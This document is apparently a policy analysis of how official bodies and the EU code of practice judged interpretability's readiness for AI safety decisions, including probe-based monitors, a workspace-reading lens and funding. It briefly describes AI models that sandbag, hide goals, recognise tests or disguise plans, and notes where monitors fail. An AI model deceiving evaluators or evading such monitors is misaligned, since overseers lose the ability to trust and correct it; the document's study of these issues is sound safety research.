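A second check makes the numbers manageable. Suppose a language model reads only the 10,098 exchanges the probe flagged, about 1% of the traffic, and that it confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. The middle column of the table shows the result. The last column assumes that it wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless ones.

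| | Probe alone | Second check, 1% wrongly confirmed | Second check, 10% wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 99 | 89 | 89 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1% | 47% | 8% |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Hours of human checking | 840 | 16 | 91 |

The last column is probably closer to reality. The harmless exchanges that reach the second check are those the probe has already wrongly flagged, such as a student's question about how a famous data breach worked, and the language model may well flag them too. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless security questions that looked like attacks, though it flagged very little ordinary traffic.

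The second check also makes the system miss 11 harmful exchanges instead of one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. A company might accept the extra misses for stolen passwords but not for instructions to make a pathogen, where it may prefer more false alarms. A probe can therefore be ready for one use but not for another, even with the same test results.

### Reading what a model is ready to say

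In July 2026, Anthropic returned to the more ambitious goal of understanding how a model thinks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey et al., 2026) proposed that language models contain something that works like the "global workspace" of some theories of human consciousness. In those theories, most of the brain's processing is automatic, and only a small part becomes available for a person to report and reason with.

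The team used a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, explains that the lens measures an activation's average effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts. Researchers can therefore identify concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", even if it has not yet written them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations with the thoughts that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning.

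A tool like this could help with safety by giving evaluators something to read if models stopped writing out their reasoning. It also doesn't need a labelled example of every concept it finds. If a model were planning to deceive someone, the plan might well pass through the workspace.

The same theory implies a serious limit, however, because a monitor that reads only the workspace can't rule out a problem elsewhere if most of a model's processing happens outside it. Such a monitor would be more useful for catching a model that is aware of its hidden goal than one that isn't, and Taylor at AISI suspects that the unaware models are the ones auditors now fail to catch.

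Anthropic invited comments from outside experts and collected them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had helped develop the theory that inspired the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that they exchanged questions and answers with Lindsey over several rounds, and that the paper changed partly in response. Such scrutiny can improve a paper, but it isn't an independent replication, and both commentators have an interest in the theory's success. The scientific claim could also be right without the tool being ready for safety decisions. To establish that readiness, somebody would have to show that the lens finds dangerous tendencies that a probe or a second language model misses.

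### Do the pessimists undervalue the field?

Several researchers think the negative results have made people too pessimistic. They are mostly responding to Google DeepMind and one another, but their arguments apply equally to the official assessments.

One objection is that the tests were badly chosen. When a linear probe detects harmful intent almost perfectly, no other method can improve on it much, so losing to the probe is weak evidence about whether understanding helps with harder problems. Interpretability should be most useful where nobody has labelled examples or knows what to look for, as in the hidden-objective audit. This is a good argument against dismissing the whole field because of *AxBench*, but it doesn't show that the field is ready, since it has the fewest demonstrated successes on the harder problems.

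Another argument is that the goal is too important to abandon. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* concedes that autoencoders were no help in its author's own interpretability research. It still calls them the best attempt so far at separating out a model's concepts, and says that finding those concepts is the only way to fully understand how language models think. That may be right, and it is a reason to fund the research, but an assessment of readiness has to judge what the methods can do today.

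In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one commenter criticised the demand for practical results. He argued that major scientific advances often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to predict the uses of their theories. Another commenter, who had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the disappointment was "entirely foreseeable". The first commenter has a point about how science works, but a developer who wants to release a model next month can't rely on a theory that may become useful in 20 years. The official bodies were mostly writing about decisions of that kind.

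Barez and colleagues fall between the two sides. They support the research, and the central question of their survey is whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the dangerous failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also list false confidence and wasted resources among the risks of relying on interpretability. Bengio was a senior adviser to the survey, so its agreement with the International AI Safety Report is weaker support than agreement from a wholly separate group would be.

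### Which official sentences have aged well

The January 2025 Report's description of interpretability tools as unreliable has held up very well, as has the statement that they had "not yet proven useful and reliable" for editing a model's behaviour. The autoencoder studies have since given the description much better support than its original citations did. On editing behaviour, prompting still outperformed autoencoder steering in May 2026, even with better labels.

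The most optimistic sentence in that Report, that there was "no clear barrier" to scaling up automated interpretability, looks worse. An automated system had already labelled autoencoder features on a large scale, and the quality of those labels was part of the reason autoencoders did so badly in *AxBench*. Google DeepMind reports that AI agents can now carry out some investigations, but the barrier was accuracy, and more automation doesn't remove it.

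The January 2025 judgment that it was "still unclear whether" the methods would help with training and testing was reasonable at the time. It is still about right for training, but it was out of date for testing by the end of the year, because Anthropic had used a white-box method to repair an evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Singapore Consensus was right in 2025 to call for comparisons with baselines, although it should have included cost in the comparison. Its 2026 verdict that the practical value of mechanistic techniques is "unclear" fits the evidence on autoencoders but would be misleading if applied to probes. AISI's *Loss of Oversight* avoided this problem by judging simple and advanced techniques separately.

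The biggest understatement of the field's readiness was the January 2025 Report's remark that it is "sometimes" possible to detect the internal states involved in harmful behaviour. A year later, Google DeepMind was doing something close to this in a public product. However, "sometimes" is still accurate when the attacker knows that the probe is there.

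## How far do the assessments agree, and how independent are they of one another?

The three assessments agree that interpretability is not ready to justify a high-stakes decision by itself, though none dismisses it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the same people worked on the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, and the Consensus took much of its material from the Report. AISI's assessment is the most independent, since it rests partly on the institute's own experiments.

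### The verdicts side by side

The table shows each body's position on the four tests of maturity. The Report's entries come from January 2025, the Consensus's from July 2026, and AISI's from 2025 and 2026, so some differences may reflect only when the texts were published.

| Test | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| True descriptions | Tools are unreliable and can mislead | Techniques "can suggest" what a model assesses to be true | Unclear whether lie detectors respond to intent |
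| Advantage over a baseline | Editing can cost less than retraining; no general comparison | "Unclear" | Depends on the task |
| Large models | "No clear barrier" to scaling up automated work | Some leading developers use the techniques | Unclear whether mechanistic research will scale |
| Basis for a decision | "Still unclear" for training and testing | A supplement to alignment evaluations | "A promising backstop", not a replacement |

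The bodies come closest to agreement in the last row. They differ most about large models, where AISI treats as an open question something the Report stated fairly confidently.

They also disagree about what a new method has to achieve. The Consensus says it should compete with simpler methods, whereas AISI expects white-box and black-box methods to have advantages in different situations. Google DeepMind's results with Gemini, where a probe and a language model worked best together, favour AISI's view.

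The Report questions whether interpretability could ever guarantee a model's safety, while AISI wanted to fund research towards such guarantees. The two positions are compatible, because a funder can sensibly support research that is unlikely to succeed.

### The people in common

Bengio chairs the Report and helped plan both editions of the Consensus. Three of the other seven planners in 2025 (Dawn Song, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang) were senior advisers to that year's Report. Sören Mindermann was its scientific lead, and he advised Bengio while the team planned the 2026 edition. Stephen Casper was in the writing group of both editions. Mindermann and Casper were two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Consensus.

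Bengio and colleagues also list three of the 2026 Report's five lead writers and chapter leads (Stephen Clare, Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray) as contributors to the 2026 Consensus. The contributor lists don't show who drafted which passage, so a reader can't tell whether the same person wrote the verdicts on interpretability in both documents.

AISI's connection to the Report is mainly administrative. Bengio names eight AISI staff in the secretariat for the 2025 edition, and Bengio and colleagues name nine for 2026. Bengio wrote that the UK government had agreed to the writers' complete independence. Three AISI employees also contributed to the 2025 Consensus, including Freya Hempleman, who worked in the Report's secretariat for both editions. This overlap in staff could have spread opinions between the bodies, but it is much weaker evidence of shared judgement than Casper's role as a writer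 of both documents.

### The sources in common

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) merges research proposals from the Report and AISI. It also uses the Report's definition of general-purpose AI, models its three-part structure on the Report, and links some of its chapters to the corresponding chapters there. When the Consensus repeats a judgement from the Report, its drafters may have reached that judgement separately or carried it over.

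Both editions of the Consensus also rely on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review that Apollo Research compiled from the views of nearly 30 researchers. The 2026 edition cites the review twice in its only paragraph on mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems* says the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it makes satisfactory progress on most of its goals.

Several of the review's authors had a part in the official assessments:

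- **Casper** worked on every full edition of the Report and the Consensus.
- **Max Tegmark**, a physicist at MIT, helped to plan both editions of the Consensus and to coordinate the writing of the first.
- **Alejandro Ortega** of Apollo Research contributed to the 2025 Consensus.
- **Joseph Bloom**, then at Decode Research, now leads AISI's Model Transparency team.
- **Stella Biderman** of EleutherAI was an informal reviewer of the 2026 Report.

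So when the Consensus cites the review, some of its drafters are citing their own work. The published review can't have influenced the January 2025 Report, because the Report's team stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Casper's involvement in both the review and the Report could still help explain why they reached similar conclusions.

Most of the review's authors work on these tools, which makes their admissions of weakness more credible. But Apollo Research compiled the review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds science, and researchers in almost any field would describe their field to a possible funder as "immature but promising". Michael Belinsky of Schmidt Sciences also contributed to the 2025 Consensus. None of this suggests that anyone acted improperly, but the three documents share an optimistic bias, so none of them can be used to correct the others.

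Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, whose experiments found that sparse autoencoders added little to simpler probes, also contributed to the 2025 Consensus and may have influenced its requirement that new techniques beat black-box baselines. This overlap doesn't make the experiments less convincing, since other researchers can repeat them, but the experiments and the Consensus aren't fully independent confirmations of the same point.

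### How much the overlap matters

Suppose an assessment team calls a field "not ready" 90% of the time when it is not ready and 30% of the time when it is. One such verdict favours "not ready" by 3 to 1, and three independent ones favour it by 27 to 1.

Now let $c$ be the chance that a later team simply adopts the first team's view. The ratio by which each later verdict of "not ready" favours that conclusion is

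$$R = \frac{c + 0.9(1-c)}{c + 0.3(1-c)}$$

If $c$ is 0.5, $R$ is about 1.46, and the three verdicts together favour "not ready" by about 6.4 to 1. A reader who started undecided would be 75% confident in "not ready" after one verdict, 87% after three overlapping ones and 96% after three independent ones.

These figures are invented, but $R$ never falls below 1 for any possible value of $c$. A copied verdict adds little or no information, and it isn't evidence that the first verdict was wrong. To show that the first verdict was wrong, a critic would need an experiment with a different result, or a sign that the shared writers had ignored contrary evidence.

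The value of $c$ is probably high for the Consensus and lower for AISI, which drew partly on its own interviews and experiments. Some overlap is unavoidable, because few people know enough about both interpretability and AI risk to write such a text. Casper's published views are also mixed. He has criticised interpretability tools, but he also co-wrote a paper arguing that black-box access isn't enough for rigorous audits.

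### What specialists said in a separate survey

A survey of specialists provides a partial check from outside the three bodies. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They designed the survey before the January 2025 Report came out and collected responses from 21 December 2024 to 4 March 2025, before the first Singapore meeting.

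Respondents rated only areas they knew, from 1 to 5. They judged importance by whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. They judged tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

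| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.5 | 12 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 | 13 |

The specialists thought both areas mattered, but they were more optimistic about checking and using existing methods than about understanding how models reason. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the second, deeper kind of research probably needs larger programmes lasting several years. This roughly matches AISI's distinction between simple techniques that developers can use now and advanced ones that aren't ready. It also suggests that funding the tests would clarify some of what the official texts call "unclear".

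The ranking of validating interpretability methods is fragile because only eight people rated its importance and seven rated its tractability. If one of those seven had scored its tractability one point higher, the area would have risen to ninth. A score one point lower would have put it fifteenth at best, with an average below 4, the intended minimum for the list of most promising areas. The area in twelfth place was already below that minimum, so the researchers didn't apply the rule consistently.

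The survey wasn't completely independent of the official assessments either. Its list of research areas drew on a 2024 review of safety problems by Anwar and colleagues, which the 2025 Consensus also used. The researchers mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, so many respondents were probably rating their own field. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part. The responses were anonymous, so there is no way to check whether any respondents also worked on the Report or the Consensus.

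The survey also measured the promise of future research, not readiness. A specialist could score interpretability highly while believing that no current method is reliable enough for a safety decision. The results are therefore compatible with the official assessments, but they are stronger evidence for the recommendation to do more research than for the judgement that the methods aren't ready.

### Other institutes, the UN and the United States

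A joint verdict from the national AI institutes would be less independent than it might appear from the number of countries, because staff from the British, French, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes contributed to the 2025 Consensus, though as individuals. Comparing results from several institutes that ran the same white-box test separately would be more informative than another statement from many of the same people.

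The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may not provide an independent second opinion on interpretability. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 Report partly to complement that panel, which they describe as considering broader concerns such as human rights and fairness. If the panel leaves frontier safety techniques to the Report, it will not check the Report's verdict on interpretability. The two are also already connected, because the UN nominates a member of the Report's advisory panel.

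The United States nominated Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce to the Report's advisory panel in 2025 but did not back the 2026 edition. Bengio doesn't explain the change in his foreword. The reason may well have been political, because the Trump administration had already begun to dismantle federal AI safety rules by the time the first edition came out.

The US government's absence from the 2026 edition isn't evidence of a scientific disagreement about interpretability. The Report lost that government's support and comments, but it kept much of the American expertise most relevant to this subject. Researchers at American universities still helped to write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it. OpenAI was not listed as a reviewer of the 2025 edition.

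### Is the question itself too technical?

Even fully independent teams can make the same mistake if they frame a problem in the same way. The policy researcher Roel Dobbe raised this concern a week after the January 2025 Report appeared. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that use a model, and that engineers can't make AI safe by working on the model alone.

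The three bodies mostly judge whether a method reveals something true and useful about a model, so a company can learn little from their agreement about whether its own staff could act on the result. For example, a probe could correctly detect that a coding agent is planting security holes but protect nobody, because the employee who sees the alarm at night has no authority to stop the agent.

Dobbe acknowledges that the Report calls for a "system safety" approach, which considers technical, human and organisational factors together, but he points out that its executive summary leaves this out. The Report's scope is a partial defence, especially in the 2026 edition, which covers only risks from the most capable systems. This is a good reason to exclude subjects such as copyright or environmental damage, but it doesn't answer Dobbe's main criticism, because the danger from these systems also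 depends on the organisations that run them.

The 2026 team seems to have taken some of this seriously. Dobbe was an informal reviewer, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with him about identifying hazards in AI systems, was a core writer. The new edition has a section on technical and institutional challenges and another on making society more resilient.

The Consensus's omissions are easier to defend on grounds of scope, because it set out to list technical research. Song and colleagues state that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety, and the 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth main area of research. That edition's main report still excludes research on AI policy, so it doesn't consider what authority a company's safety staff would need to stop a release because of an interpretability result.

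## Did the assessments change what policymakers expected of interpretability?

There is little sign that the assessments changed what policymakers in the European Union expected of interpretability. The EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models came out in July 2025, about five months after the first full International AI Safety Report. Its safety chapter cites none of the three assessments and never uses the word "interpretability". Between an early draft and the final text, the drafters added several provisions on chains of thought. The additions fit the assessments' doubts about interpretability, but the final text gives no reason for them, and other explanations are at least as good.

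This answer applies only to the EU, because the comparison behind it covers only the EU code and its drafts. It doesn't cover British ministerial statements and parliamentary reports, the declarations of the Paris and India summits, California's frontier policy report and the law that followed, or Singapore's governance frameworks. The assessments may have had a larger or smaller effect in any of those places.

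### How to recognise influence

Policymakers read many documents and talk to many people, so it is hard to trace a rule to any one source. The table lists the kinds of evidence that could link a rule to an assessment, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|
| A policy text cites the assessment | Drafters may cite it on another subject, or to support a decision they have already made |
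| A policy text repeats its judgement on interpretability | Both texts may draw on the same research or the same people |
| Policymakers drop an earlier position after the assessment appears | Something else may have changed in the same months |
| An official names the assessment as the reason | Officials may prefer to credit a respected scientific report than a lobbyist |

When a policy cites an assessment, that is weak evidence the assessment influenced it, because citations are easy to add. If a ministry decides in March to fund AI testing and an official looks for an authoritative source to cite in April, the policy may cite an assessment that had no effect on it.

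An assessment's influence is also easy to underestimate, because legal texts have few footnotes and an adviser who has read an assessment can act on it without mentioning it. Influence is especially hard to trace when an assessment leads drafters to leave out a requirement for interpretability tests, since the only result is a missing clause. The best evidence would be an earlier draft that contained the clause. The EU code is a useful case because its drafters published several versions.

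### The citation that disappeared

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models. If the assessments had changed European expectations of interpretability, the change should appear in that chapter.

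The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, mentions the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report when explaining how the drafters chose which dangers to treat as systemic risks. One consideration was whether major international documents already recognised the danger, and the interim Report was one of four examples, alongside texts from the G7's Hiroshima process, the UN and the OECD.

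So the drafters used the Report as evidence about dangers, not tools. Anyone counting only citations would record a success for the Report, even though the citation has nothing to do with interpretability.

The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), omits the reference to the Report. The drafters had no general rule against naming outside documents, since they mention a RAND report on protecting model weights as guidance for companies. They kept most of their criteria for choosing the risks but dropped the one about recognition in major international documents, along with its four examples. The final text says only that the list of risks takes "international approaches" into account. That phrase could still cover the Report, so the missing citation doesn't suggest that the drafters had lost confidence in it.

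### What the code asks companies to do

The final chapter commits companies to state-of-the-art evaluations. Its examples of suitable methods include sets of questions, benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and model organisms, but not interpretability.

The December 2024 draft had almost the same list, so the drafters had left out interpretability before the January 2025 Report existed and included model organisms before the Singapore meeting recommended research on them. Those texts therefore can't have caused either choice. The interim Report of May 2024 came early enough to have influenced the drafters, but the draft doesn't connect it with the choice of methods.

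The larger changes concern access to a model's internals and to its written reasoning.

| Subject | December 2024 draft | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of evaluation methods | No interpretability | No interpretability |
| Access to internals | Companies work towards white-box access for more evaluators | Evaluators get activations and other internal data "as appropriate" |
| Chains of thought | Absent from the measures on evaluation, monitoring and mitigation | Outside evaluators get them, if available |
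| Opacity as a source of risk | "Lack of explainability or transparency" | "Lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" |
| Guarantees about behaviour | An example of a safety measure | An example of a safety measure |

The drafters thus treated a model's opacity as a source of danger in both versions, without asking companies to use interpretability to reduce it.

The provision on activations matters most for interpretability research. It applies to a company's own evaluators and to the independent ones that companies must normally bring in. Outsiders have often lacked access to the activations of the largest models, so the provision could help the field mature even if no rule requires anyone to use interpretability methods.

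An evaluator's access depends largely on the words "as appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary for the purpose. A company could argue that an evaluator who plans to run only behavioural tests doesn't need activations. An evaluator with an established white-box method would have a stronger claim to them, but outsiders can't easily establish such a method on the largest models without already having access.

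Time may be a tighter limit than access. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. One person working eight hours a day would have 160 hours, the same as AISI's auditors had in the first phase of their sandbagging game, when they judged one model in five correctly. A real team would be larger and would probably examine only one model, but 20 days is still not much time for methods whose results are hard to calibrate.

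The code requires access to a model's internals under some conditions but doesn't address interpretability as a method. A company's report to the EU's AI Office has to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, and the company can use interpretability results in that report.

### Reading the reasoning instead

The final text treats chains of thought more favourably than activations. After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the chains of thought of their most capable model, if it produces them, and of the version with the fewest safeguards. The corresponding list doesn't mention activations. A company can avoid giving this access only if the model counts as no more dangerous than one already judged safe.

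Chains of thought appear in several other places:

- Companies must consider monitoring features that outsiders can't see, such as hidden chains of thought.
- Suggested safety measures include removing training data that might make a model's reasoning unfaithful.
- A chain of thought that people find harder to read is an example of a change that companies may need to report to the AI Office.
- Evaluators can use reasoning traces to make their results more trustworthy, provided that the traces represent the model's "inner workings".

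That last item comes closest to a substitute for interpretability, because the drafters suggest learning about a model's internal processes by reading what it writes. But they require an evaluator to check that the reasoning is representative, which is demanding. Some checks need no access to the model's internals. For example, an evaluator can add a hint to a question and see whether the model mentions it. More general checks may well need white-box methods.

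Caution about interpretability could have led the drafters to this preference, given the timing. The provisions entered the text after December 2024, and the January 2025 Report and the Singapore Consensus both appeared before the final version. The Consensus is the more likely influence of the two, because its warning that training can teach a model to disguise its plans closely resembles a passage in the code. That passage requires companies to describe the limits of their safety measures, and its example is training on bad behaviour that makes later cases harder to identify.

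But the Singapore drafters based their warning on published research that the EU drafters could have read for themselves. And if these provisions were already in the EU draft of March 2025, the Consensus can't have caused them, because its meeting was held in late April.

A simpler explanation is that the technology had changed. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer became much more common in early 2025, and a code meant for the next generation of models had to cover them. Chains of thought are also easy to share and read, so an evaluator can start work on them the same day, whereas activations require special tools and create a greater security risk. Drafters could have preferred chains of thought for these reasons even if they had read nothing about the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

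The code also favours other methods for dealing with models that hide their abilities. Its examples of ways to prevent deception during evaluations include further training and better prompts, but not probes. Five months later, training was the most effective way to expose sandbagging in AISI's game, which seems to support that choice. The drafters can't have relied on that result, and the December 2024 draft had already suggested training and prompting to bring out a model's full abilities.

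### The reasons the drafters gave

The drafters give reasons for some of their choices, but in the final chapter they never name an assessment as the reason for a provision or mention that interpretability is immature.

The stated concern about access to a model's internals is security. Somebody who can study them may be better able to steal the model or break its safeguards, and this would be true even if interpretability worked perfectly. The December 2024 draft made white-box access depend on a cost-benefit analysis of the risk to the model's security, and Samwald and colleagues kept a similar condition.

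The December 2024 draft suggests safety measures without requiring any particular one, on the grounds that the field has few established solutions "that are known to work" and that a fixed list might become outdated or even do harm. This is close to the interim Report's warning that every technical method has limitations, so it is some evidence of the second kind of influence in the table, a repeated judgement. But the judgement covers all technical safety measures, not just interpretability, and anyone who knew the field in 2024 could have reached it without the Report.

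Immaturity alone can't explain why interpretability is missing, because the drafters were evidently willing to name a method that didn't work yet. Both versions list techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour, although the January 2025 Report stated that no such guarantees existed for current models.

Interpretability may have been left out of the list of safety measures partly because it finds problems but doesn't fix them. That wouldn't explain its absence from the list of evaluation methods, where it would fit well. The drafters may also have thought their general references to access and transparency were enough.

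### Bengio's two roles

Yoshua Bengio chaired the group responsible for the EU code's technical safety measures while also chairing the International AI Safety Report and helping to plan the Singapore Consensus. The European Commission appointed him and the other chairs as independent experts about nine months before the code came out, according to their joint statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

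He didn't need to cite the Report to bring its judgements into the discussion, so the absence of citations is weak evidence that the Report had no influence. It is quite possible that its view of interpretability shaped the code through him.

But Bengio's influence is separate from the Report's. If the Commission had appointed him without the Report ever existing, he would presumably have held much the same opinions about interpretability, so the Report itself would have made almost no difference. The Report could still have mattered, because writing it may have changed his mind or chairing it may have helped him get the EU appointment, but there is no direct evidence for either. The only selection criteria the chairs mention are expertise, experience, independence, and diversity of gender and geography.

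He was also one of many contributors. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with hundreds of participants. An initial consultation received 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts received 354 and 336. The chairs also held workshops with the AI companies and met representatives of EU governments. In their opening statement, the chairs credit this feedback, the research literature on AI governance, international approaches and industry practice, but don't single out any of the assessments.

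### How the code could come to require interpretability

The code does not mention interpretability, but it commits companies to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. If an interpretability method became part of the state of the art, a company might have to use it even if the code's text had not changed.

The drafters changed their definition of a state-of-the-art evaluation. In December 2024 they defined it as one "accepted by the majority of AI safety researchers" as among the best indicators of what a model can do or tends to do. The official assessments try to summarise expert opinion, so they would have been very useful evidence under that definition. A company could have pointed to the January 2025 Report's "still unclear" and reasonably concluded that it had no obligation to use interpretability.

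The final definition refers to "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" and doesn't mention a majority, so a method could be at the forefront while most researchers still doubt it. The assessments are therefore less useful to a company that wants to avoid interpretability, and individual demonstrations carry more weight.

A company's model might behave perfectly in every test but seem to detect when it is being tested. The code requires the company to use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. Anthropic dealt with a case like this by suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests and measuring its behaviour again. The AI Office could argue that other companies should now do something similar, and a company could reply that the intervention has uncertain side effects and isn't appropriate for its model. The code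 doesn't settle that argument or tell the AI Office to consult the Report, the Consensus or AISI. If officials do consult them, the assessments could affect European policy most through how officials apply the code.

### Amodei's essay on interpretability

Company leaders have also told governments what to expect of interpretability. The most prominent example is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody understands how the models work, and that recent research offers a realistic chance of fixing this.

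Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's forecast is more cautious, in that he would bet strongly on a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

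He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If those dates are right, the dangerous systems could arrive several years before the tool for checking them.

One of Amodei's two requests of governments is for export controls on advanced chips to China. He thinks these could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If such systems arrived in 2027, even the full two years would last only until 2029, a year before the earliest date in his forecast for interpretability. The plan therefore works only if powerful AI comes later than he fears or interpretability progresses faster than he predicts. He says partial progress would also help, which is fair, because a tool that finds half of a model's problems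 is much better than none.

He also asks for a law that makes companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He doesn't want governments to require the tests themselves. The practice is too "nascent and undeveloped", he writes, and "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

Anthropic stands to gain from several of these proposals. Amodei writes that the company is investing in interpretability start-ups and will try to use the research for commercial advantage. Export controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors. His admission that the tests aren't ready is more credible than his optimism, since it goes against his company's claim to lead the field. But it also supports the conclusion that governments shouldn't require the tests, which suits most AI companies.

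### Telling the influences apart

Amodei's essay and the assessments support the same policy, so it is difficult to tell which of them influenced policymakers. The assessments describe interpretability as promising but unready, and a policymaker who believed either them or Amodei would support the research without requiring companies to rely on it. A law that encourages interpretability but doesn't mandate it is therefore not evidence that one had more influence than the other.

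Amodei and the January 2025 Report differ more about the future. Amodei expects scans of this kind to become a key part of how companies test their most capable models, so a policymaker he persuaded might write a rule that takes effect once the tools are good enough, or schedule a review for 2027. The Report doubted that interpreting a neural network could ever support a guarantee of safety, so a policymaker it persuaded would be less likely to plan for such a rule. The EU code has no trigger or review date for interpretability, which doesn't help show which view its drafters found more persuasive.

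The timing makes it less likely that the essay had a major influence on the code. Written feedback on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, before Amodei published. The December 2024 draft already proposed making companies report to the AI Office on their safety practices for each model. The final chapter requires companies to submit those reports but doesn't specifically require them to describe their use of interpretability, which was the distinctive part of Amodei's proposal. AI companies could also influence the text more directly, through workshops the chairs held with them.

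The code also doesn't show officials citing Amodei more than the assessments. The final chapter cites neither, and the only relevant citation in the December 2024 draft, which came out four months before his essay, is to the interim Report. This comparison doesn't cover speeches, parliamentary debates or laws outside the EU, where his essay may have been quoted far more often.

Amodei's account suggests that the question would be hard to settle in California. Anthropic had proposed disclosure rules in its response to the state's expert group on frontier models, and Amodei notes that the group "itself mentions some of the same ideas". A disclosure requirement in a later Californian law could therefore have come from the company, the expert group, or sources that both had read. To credit one of the assessments, someone would need to find a draft that changed after the assessment appeared, or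 an official who said why the draft changed.

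## Did the assessments move research funding?

AISI awarded grants to study its own research questions, and at least one of them pays for interpretability work. These grants are the only clear link between the three assessments and public research money in the UK or Canada. The stated reasons for the main British and Canadian programmes don't include the International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus. Private funders were already paying for interpretability work two years before either text was first published.

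This leaves open whether US agencies funded the interpretability research that the White House requested in July 2025, and whether the assessments affected public research programmes in Singapore and the EU.

### Sixty projects and £27 million

The Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's fund for outside research, opened on 30 July 2025, and researchers had six weeks to submit a first application, according to the institute's *How to apply*.

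The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported in February 2026 that more than 800 applications had come from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and chose 60 projects, about one in 13 of the original applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

If all £27 million had gone into 60 grants, the average would have been £450,000. The true average may be lower, because not all the support on offer was cash. Transformer's news report *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* mentions computing resources from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and venture capital for commercial work.

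The fund started with just over £15 million from a coalition that included AISI, its Canadian counterpart, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Another £12 million followed in February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute joined. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half the increase. It said its money would not influence which projects AISI selected, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

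The AI Security Institute (AISI) then changed its plans. In March 2026, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect a new funding round that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The change affects every subject the fund covers, so it isn't a sign that AISI lost interest in interpretability in particular.

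### How much of it pays for interpretability?

Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists interpretability as one of about eleven research areas in the fund's call. AISI did not promise to divide the money equally among the areas, which would have given interpretability about £2.5 million. It warned applicants not to read the amount of detail on each area as a sign of its importance, and it welcomed projects that fitted none of the areas.

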